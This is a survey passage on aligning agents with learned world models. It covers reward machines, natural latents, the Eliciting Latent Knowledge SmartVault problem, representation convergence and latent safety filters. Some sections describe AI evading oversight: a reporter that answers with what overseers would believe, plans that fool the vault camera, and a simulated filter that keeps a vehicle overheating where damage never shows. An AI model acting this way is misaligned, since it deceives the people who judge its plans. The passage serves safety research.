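| Waiting for a parcel | *loaded* | Delivering | 0 |
| Delivering | *at-office* | Finished | 1 |

The stage serves as a memory. The robot should get a reward for arriving at the office only if it picked up a parcel first, and its current position doesn't show whether it did. Once the agent knows the stage as well as the state, ordinary reinforcement learning works again.

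If the building replaces the robot with one that has an arm, a camera and a learned latent state, the formula and the machine stay the same, but engineers have to write a new labelling function. The new function might define *loaded* by the force on the gripper instead of a switch under a tray. Only the statement of the goal carries over, so the new robot must still learn how to carry out a delivery. The goal keeps its meaning only if the new labelling function applies *loaded* to the same situations as the old one, including cases such as the bucket.

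Recent experiments on "zero-shot" transfer keep the environment and the propositions the same but give the agent formulas it has never practised. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) introduced StructLTL, which converts a formula into an automaton (a diagram of stages like a reward machine's) and extracts the sequences of conditions that would satisfy it. A neural network then uses a sequence to guide the agent. StructLTL followed unseen formulas better than the previous best methods.

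*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tested its method on 16 complex formulas, eight from earlier research and eight new ones with longer sequences and more prohibitions. One tells the agent to avoid *a* until it reaches *b*, then avoid *c* until it reaches *d*, then avoid *e* until it reaches *f*. So an agent can recombine known propositions in long, unfamiliar orders. But StructLTL, like the methods it improves on, receives a perfect labelling function from the simulator, so it doesn't have to work out which propositions are true, a problem that a new robot would raise.

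Real labelling functions make mistakes, and a reward machine can make a brief mistake permanent. Suppose the tray switch gives a false *loaded* signal in 1% of seconds, independently from one second to the next. One false signal moves the machine to "Delivering", and the robot then earns its reward for arriving with an empty tray. Over a 100-second drive, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the robot would be rewarded for most empty trips of that length.

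Methods that allow for noise can recover much of what is lost. Parac (2026) tested one such method, Prob-IRM, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Prob-IRM learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain examples, to look for a machine that fits as many of the low-uncertainty histories as possible. The agent alternates between learning the machine and learning to act. At several levels of noise, Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a machine written by hand, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

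The method relies most on the labels with the least uncertainty, so it suits a sensor that flickers. But with the bucket, the switch closes firmly and stays closed, so the label is wrong but looks certain, and taking more readings doesn't correct it.

### LeCun's fixed cost and Byrnes's objection

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combines a fixed goal with a learned world model. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent tries to minimise a single number that represents its discomfort. The intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired, computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In the paper, LeCun also suggests costs that would make the agent enjoy human company and dislike human pain. He insists that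 the intrinsic cost must never change, so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) replied in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write such a cost, and he tried to fill in the missing details. People would watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or pain. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and the designers would freeze it inside the cost module. Byrnes points out that a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the robot for it, might get an excellent score. The robot would also search for situations that score well, and in some of those the network's prediction would be wrong.

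In the comments, a reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes its input from the world model's latent variables, not from raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the scoring network more reliable in new situations, but thought it could make the labels much harder to produce. A latent state may encode how the agent is thinking about a scene, such as whether it is attending to a person's physical comfort or to their distress, and labellers can't see that. Byrnes then asked how a cost module that never changes could read latent variables that keep changing as the world model learns.

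Another commenter suggested slowing changes to the world model by holding its high-level variables nearly constant within each version of the system, perhaps for five years at a time, so that the cost module and the public could keep up. Dreamer 4 does something similar on a much shorter timescale by freezing its encoder while the policy trains. Freezing stops the variables from changing, but it also gives up part of the reason for learning them, and it leaves the agent with a fixed vocabulary that no person wrote for as long as the freeze lasts. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a separate post replying to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture.

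LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly, but he has since restated his general position. In August 2025 he called for hard-wired guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. These included obedience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks of AI agents, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

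A rule against running people over is much easier to write than a cost function for human pain, but it still needs a labelling function for "person". Engineers could train a person detector on camera images and freeze it, so that later changes to the world model would not affect it. That would work for the robot's present surroundings. But LeCun's agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences, and a joint-embedding model predicts latent states, not images, so the detector would have no input for predicted futures. To apply the rule to them, engineers would need either a decoder that turns predicted states back into images or a hazard classifier trained on the latent states, and they would have to check or retrain either one whenever the encoder changed.

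## Translating an agent's variables into human concepts

A rule such as "don't run people over" uses the human concept "person", but a learned latent state has no variable with that name. According to Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, an agent that learns what people want by watching them must therefore choose whether to express a person's values in the person's own vocabulary, which has variables like "happiness", or in the vocabulary of its own world model.

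The planner can directly use a result expressed in the agent's vocabulary, but the agent still needs the human vocabulary to explain people's mistakes, because people act on their own picture of the world. If someone walks across a wet floor that they believe is dry, an agent that assumes they share its model has to conclude either that they wanted to slip or that they made a mistake it can't explain. To explain the mistake, it would have to model the person's belief that the floor was dry.

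Taylor therefore preferred the human vocabulary, though it makes planning harder. The agent could look for plans that seem good in the person's model, but it would then ignore its own better predictions. A plan that relies on physics the person has never heard of would appear to do nothing. The alternative is to translate the person's goal into the agent's model, perhaps with de Blanc's method. The translation must then be right for almost every future the planner might consider, because the planner searches for the highest score and could pick a single terrible future that was mistranslated as good. Taylor was pessimistic about finding such a translation, especially for concepts like autonomy, which depend partly on what people value and may be useless for prediction.

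John Wentworth later called the underlying difficulty "the pointers problem". People care about things they know only as hidden variables in their own models of the world. A designer has to point the agent at whatever corresponds to those variables in the agent's model, but that model may contain nothing that does.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a corresponding quantity must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two places or two times. Each model also has hidden variables of its own, which Wentworth and Lorell call latents. Three definitions do the work:

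- Alice and Bob agree on observables if their models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else.
- A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once Λ is known, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anything that one part reveals about the other then goes through Λ.
- A latent Λ′ is redundant if either part is enough to work it out, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

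A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

Their first theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. The proof is short in the exact case. When the mediator Λ is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal the redundant variable Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. Λ′ therefore has only one value for each value of Λ, so it is a function of Λ.

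Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. She knows only that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and that their two models agree on observables. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so by the first theorem Bob's latent determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, assuming that Alice's latent mediates too. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could equally use X₂. If translation is guaranteed, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the definition of redundancy. Translation is therefore guaranteed if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

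Any rule about a natural latent in a person's world model has an exact equivalent in a learned world model, however training has mixed the learned variables.

Real cases are approximate, and the theorem allows for that. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain, on average, after seeing just one of the two parts. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is then at most

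ε_med + 2ε_red.

### A gas, a coin and a wet floor

When a gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature is very nearly a natural latent for any two well-separated regions of the gas. It is redundant, because measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of it. It also mediates between the regions, because once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the motion in the other.

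This helps with de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If the agent's new quantum model makes the same predictions about the two regions and explains the connection between them, the model's variables must determine the temperature, at least approximately.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant because the second batch occasionally has a different median. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first median.

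That figure is easy to check. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The median doesn't determine the bias as closely, because someone who knows that heads were in the majority still can't tell whether the bias was 0.6 or 0.9.

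The delivery robot's wet floor shows how much the choice of X₁ and X₂ matters. Let X₁ be the morning's camera image of the short route and X₂ the wheels' record of slips that day. Suppose the floor stays wet or dry all day, and the image always shows which but gives no other information about slips. Wetness then mediates between X₁ and X₂. As before, 20% of days are wet, and each trip on a wet day has a 50% chance of a slip.

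| Trips in the record | Uncertainty about wetness left after reading the record |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 bits |
| One | 0.45 bits |
| Ten | 0.003 bits |

With one trip a day, wetness is far from redundant. A rival model whose only hidden variable is "the robot will slip on this trip" fully explains the link between image and wheels, but you couldn't recover wetness from that variable. With ten trips a day, every model that explains the link must determine whether the floor is wet to within about 0.003 bits. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping many observations into two large blocks, which usually gives much tighter bounds.

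### What the theorem leaves open

A concept that matters to people may not be a natural latent of any parts of the world. Two parts have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and accounts for everything they have in common. Whether a person in the corridor feels threatened by the robot probably fails this test, because neither their face nor their walking speed is enough on its own to determine it.

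The agreement condition also excludes many world models that engineers build. The value-equivalent model in which every trip on the short route takes exactly nine minutes doesn't match anyone's predictions about slips. A joint-embedding model that has dropped an unpredictable patch from its latent state doesn't capture how one view of the patch relates to another. The guarantee also doesn't apply when an agent predicts better than people do, at least for the observations on which their predictions differ.

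Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a translation function exists. It gives no method for finding the function and no limit on how complicated it might be. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### The diamond in the vault

Training might produce the translation if people supplied enough examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines this possibility. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many mechanisms too complicated for its owners to operate. A predictor forecasts the rest of the camera's video from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and a planner picks the actions whose forecast looks best.

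Some action sequences might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast would still look perfect. But to make that forecast, the predictor must in some sense have represented the fake. If people could extract from the predictor whether the diamond was still in the room, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

The designers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

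The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people think of a diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks which description fits. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

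| Situation | In the training data? | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors lock and the robber leaves with nothing | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Robber carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| Robber clumsily swaps in a lump of glass | Yes | No | "No" | "No" |
| A plan nobody can follow leaves a perfect fake | No | No | "No" | "Yes" |

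The two reporters give the same answers throughout the training data, so they have the same training error. Adding many more examples of the same kind doesn't change this, because people can label an example confidently only if what they believe about it is true, and in those cases the human simulator is right too. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the direct translator, which answers correctly.

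Christiano and colleagues also consider training data in which one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the result knowing what really happened. If the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

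But a better imitator, which simulates an observer who patiently checks all 100 flaws, still fits the new data perfectly. It would miss a method of tampering that no human concept covers, and a planner that thinks further ahead than people do could find one. Christiano and colleagues also try giving the labellers AI assistance and letting them revise their own picture of the world, but conclude that none of these data strategies is enough in the worst case. They then look for ways to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, and find counterexamples to those too.

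These arguments concern what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, and they find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is a reporter's most natural way to answer. A sceptic could compare the problem to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats the others on every conceivable dataset but rarely matter in practice. The comparison is partly fair, but people can ignore those theorems because learning methods have succeeded on so many real datasets. It is much harder to check a reporter's answers about undetectable tampering, because nobody has the correct answers.

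Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, as a gap in their own argument, that they had no general reason to expect functions from the predictor's variables to human ones to exist. The theorem in *Natural Latents* gives such a reason for natural latents, but only over observations that people and the predictor forecast in the same way, and their forecasts differ for the plans that matter most in the vault.

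### Do neural networks converge on the same representation?

A direct translator would be easier to learn if the predictor's variables already resembled human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell treat a large degree of convergence as the normal outcome, based partly on evidence from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

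Huh and colleagues tested whether vision and language models represent things in similar ways. They gave a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the captions. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that the vision model placed closest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that the language model placed closest. The score is the fraction of the two lists that match. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. But the highest agreement between vision and language was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. With roughly a thousand pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

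Several groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more accidental similarity, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity was left. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

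How much two models' neighbours overlap depends on the size of the test collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more pictures. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs, but 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same photograph of a car because there are only a few cars. In a large one, the vision model finds a car at the same angle while the language model finds a caption naming the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so not every pair drops this far. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement between vision and language was stable. They take this as evidence that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within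 each one differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the dispute comes from measures of different strictness. Enlarging the collection while keeping the same number of neighbours makes the test stricter, which accounts for at least part of the collapse Koepke and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues also trace the lost trend in overall similarity partly to how Gröger and colleagues corrected a score taken from the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the overall structure converges.

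Some of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, not from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so training made these models less alike overall. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards.

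### Two world models of the same maze

Most of this work concerns networks that classify pictures or predict text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the closest test for planning agents. They trained versions of DINO-WM, a latent world model, to predict how the same simulated environment would respond to actions. The versions differed only in the frozen image encoder that supplied their input.

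Over ten rounds of training, agreement about which situations were alike generally increased among predictors with transformer encoders (transformers are the architecture behind most language models). Agreement usually dropped at first, when the predictors began to transform their inputs, and then often recovered, so it wasn't simply inherited from the encoders. The version with a ResNet encoder, an older design, never came close to the others.

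The researchers then cut the predictors in half and joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another. They trained only small networks to connect the halves, then used each hybrid to plan. In a simple maze, the hybrids succeeded on 72% to 90% of attempts. In a task that involved getting past a wall, their success rates ranged from zero to 64%. The two worst hybrids both began with layers from the weakest planner of the three. The researchers suggest that those layers lacked information the task required, which a connecting network can't supply.

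These were favourable conditions, with one environment, one predictor design and a translator trained for each pair, yet translation quality ranged from good to useless. A little retraining may therefore not be enough to carry a rule over to a new encoder.

### From other networks to people

Even if networks converge, they might converge on something other than human concepts. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could make networks look human even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect convergence only from systems that perform well on many tasks. A robot trained for a single job may learn shortcuts that have little to do with how people or other systems represent the world, and Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way of representing the world's state.

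Vision models that converge with one another also seem to converge with people, which is somewhat encouraging for translation. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), the vision models that best matched activity in people's visual cortex were also the most similar to one another, and they tended to perform better.

The evidence from language is more mixed. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) tested how well ratings of meaning predict the brain activity shared by a speaker and a listener. Ratings from language models did about as well as ratings from people, but the models relied on different dimensions of meaning, or on the same dimensions arranged differently. A designer therefore can't conclude from the overall score alone that the models use human concepts.

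For a safety rule, the details inside a category can matter more than the category. Broad agreement between a robot's representations and human concepts might be enough to find something like "person" in its latent state. But a rule that stops the robot for people also has to cover someone crouching behind a trolley and ignore a poster of a face. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language networks was weakest on fine distinctions like these, although they compared the networks with each other and not with people.

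Similarity scores also apply only to the inputs used to compute them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. The direct translator and the human simulator are an extreme case, since they agree on every example in the training data and disagree about the perfect fake. Researchers have measured convergence mostly on ordinary photographs and sentences. A planner that searches hard for high-scoring futures is likely to go beyond such inputs, and a translation that has worked on every ordinary input may then fail without warning.

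## Enforcing a safety constraint on a learned state

Engineers can enforce a single rule on a latent state without translating the whole state into human concepts. They label examples of violations, train a classifier to recognise them, and override any action that the world model predicts will lead to one. The method suits rules that are hard to write down but whose violations are easy to recognise, such as "don't spill the sweets".

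### From labelled images to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter. It takes four steps to build and run:

1. People label recorded images as safe or unsafe. An image counts as unsafe only if it shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.
2. A classifier ℓ learns to give positive numbers to latent states from safe images and negative numbers to latent states from unsafe ones.
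3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a safety value V(z) for each latent state. It also trains a backup policy, which picks the actions that keep this value as high as possible.
4. When the robot's usual controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

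The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

where f is the learned dynamics. V(z) is therefore the worst score the robot will pass through even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a bag of sweets has begun to tip. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ(z) might be 0.8. If the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.1, then V(z) = min{0.8, −0.1} = −0.1, which means that the spill is already unavoidable. The filter has to act before the value drops below zero.

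A shield is also computed by working backwards from failures, but over a finite list of written states. Latent states made of hundreds of numbers can't be listed, so reinforcement learning can only approximate V. Nakamura and colleagues start each imagined rollout from a real recorded image and, in one experiment, stop it after 25 steps, because longer rollouts drift away from the data the model was trained on.

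### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

For a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle, ordinary numerical methods can determine exactly when a collision is avoidable. From 250 starting points where it was, the backup policy working from images avoided a collision 240 times. A policy trained in the same way on the car's true position and heading did so 246 times. Learning the state from images therefore reduced performance only slightly in a task where the image shows the obstacle clearly. The filter depended on the range of the training data. When the recordings contained no right turns, it treated a collision as unavoidable from every state that needed a right turn to escape.

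In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged the scene at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while the safety value flagged it at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut toppling from 36% of runs to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

Nakamura and colleagues then had a physical robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed someone picking up the bag and spilling it. They trained a controller on demonstrations in which people lifted a sealed bag by the closed end, so that it would often spill an open one. The controller spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter didn't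 hinder a good controller, and it let a person move the bag freely until they tried to pull it up sharply by the closed end.

The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the encoder represented them as similar to the Skittles bags while the dynamics model mispredicted how they would move. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) used a filter of this type to steer a physical Unitree G1 humanoid around obstacles.

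Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly computed filter would ensure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

### Known and unknown unknowns

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines what happens when the learned state lacks the quantity that the safety rule restricts. If a designer has written "temperature" into the model, a robot without a thermometer can keep a range of plausible temperatures and narrow it as evidence arrives, as standard estimators such as the Kalman filter do. The temperature is then a known unknown. A learned state contains only what training extracted from the observations. If they never revealed the temperature, the model may have no variable for it and so no way to represent uncertainty about it. Kim and colleagues call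 this an unknown unknown.

Written variables have this advantage only for quantities the designer thought to include. The delivery robot's three-variable model can't represent uncertainty about whether the floor is wet either, because it has no variable for that.

Kim and colleagues tested two ways missing information can make a filter fail. In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. An ordinary camera can't measure heat, though it can sometimes show that wax has melted. The researchers trained one filter on camera images alone and another on camera and infrared images. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of them. The camera-only filter often intervened, but its backup policy left the pan where it was. It had not learned that lifting the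 pan makes overheating less likely.

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that error once.

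In a small simulation, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but it looks burnt in the camera image only after it drives off. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off the plate before it overheated, but with camera images alone it learned to keep the vehicle there, where the damage would never show. Nobody had trained the filter to deceive, and its labels were correct, but its predictions of failure depended on evidence that it could avoid producing. The SmartVault's owners face the same risk if they judge plans by what the camera will show.

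### How 87% accuracy hid the missing temperature

An engineer would want to find such a gap before switching on the hotplate. A common test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the safety label from the encoder's output. On the wax images, a probe on the camera encoder was right 87% of the time, which looks reasonable next to 97% for infrared.

Accuracy is misleading here because most images are safe. If 15% of them showed overheated wax, a probe that always answered "safe" would be right 85% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would be only 50%. The camera probe had an overall accuracy of 87% and a balanced accuracy of 63%. If 15% of the images were unsafe, it would have caught only about 28% of those.

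Kim and colleagues prefer normalised mutual information,

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label Y before seeing the image X, and I(Y; X) is the amount by which the image reduces it. The result runs from 0, for an image that reveals nothing about safety, to 1, for an image that settles the question. A probe that always answers "safe" scores 0. In practice, the researchers can only estimate a lower bound, based on how well the probe's probabilities fit the labels.

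| Wax test | Camera | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 |

This measure would not have caught the problem with the rice. The camera scored 0.962 there, because a spill is clearly visible once the rice is on the plate. To find the gap, the researchers had to run the world model forward and check its forecasts, but even then the two models' overall scores were almost equal, at 0.988 and 0.991. The difference appeared only in cases where their forecasts disagreed, in which the model with touch was right about three times in four.

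### Two remedies and their cost in caution

For the wax, Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera only during training. The new model received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The ordinary images contained little information about temperature, and the normalised mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. The model had learned how to respond to heat but could not measure it, so its filter lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared did, and at much more variable temperatures.

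For the rice, they left the model alone and changed the threshold using conformal calibration, a statistical method. They let the robot spill rice 50 times and noted the spill probability the model had predicted before each spill. They then set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of those 50 numbers, so that the robot could pour only if the predicted probability was lower. If the next spill comes from the same conditions as the first 50, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all 51 are ranked. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or about 12%.

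The calculation holds even when the model is poor, but a poor model needs a stricter threshold. With the camera alone, the threshold was 0.02, so the robot had to stop whenever the model predicted more than a 2% chance of a spill. With touch, the threshold was 0.24.

| Share of 50 runs in which the robot poured | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (a spill) | 14% | 14% |
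| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both versions spilled at close to the intended rate. The camera-only robot achieved this by not pouring in most runs, including 82% of the runs with an empty bottle.

### How much caution a latent state forces

Some of this caution comes from aliasing, which occurs when a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state. A filter that reads only the latent state and the action must treat an action the same way in both situations, so if it blocks the action where it is dangerous, it also blocks it where it is safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a way to measure this effect using only recorded data.

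Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells. Each recorded transition in a cell is either safe or a hazard. They define the overlap as the share of all safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. Here is a small example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
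|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 20 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 9 | Refuse |

The overlap is (20 + 10)/100 = 30%. The theorem is that any filter which makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions, because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in that cell. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum.

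In the example, the single hazard in cell B causes two thirds of the refusals of safe actions. A designer who could tolerate missing one hazard in ten could allow cell B and refuse only 10% of safe actions. A better encoder might avoid this choice by placing that hazard in a different cell from the 20 safe transitions.

The overlap is useful for comparing encoders but means little on its own, because it depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. A trained classifier can also separate safe and dangerous transitions within a cell, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the theorem's minimum for a filter that decides cell by cell.

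### Where to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. In a simulated maze, a planner pushed a ball towards a goal past a block that changed position between episodes. The encoders received camera images along with the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

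One design trained a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. Another added the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder, which only the filter used, on the safety labels. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

| | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
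|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder worked best. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. The share of episodes that ended with the ball touching a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended with it touching the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts but often stopped the ball altogether.

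Another test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs. Adding labels to the world model's training raised this to 10%, and using the separate encoder raised it to 86%. The encoder's latent state had only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two, so the other two did not fail because their latent states were too small.

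Using a separate encoder also addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that a planner and a safety check can fail together if they share a representation. But a second encoder can recover only information that the first one dropped from the image, not information that the image never contained, such as the temperature of the wax. The comparison also covers just one maze and one world model, so the same ranking may not hold elsewhere.

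### Unfamiliar situations and confident mistakes

A world model can also be wrong because its training data contained nothing like the current situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which the training data had no examples of a car entering a forbidden area. The model predicted that a car driving into the area would suddenly jump to a safe place. A safety filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

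Their remedy is to train several small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much their predictions differ. The differences tend to be large where data was scarce. If they exceed a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, and the backup policy learns to avoid it along with known failures. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the share of failures was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. But the new filter overrode the controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and the share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

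The networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, placed a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, which made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The networks disagreed no more inside the patch than outside it, and the filter based on disagreement did not prevent a crash.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder produces a moment later. The filter then uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a certain distance of its next prediction. That distance grows when recent predictions have been wrong and shrinks when they were accurate. On the slippery patch, this filter steered the car away in time.

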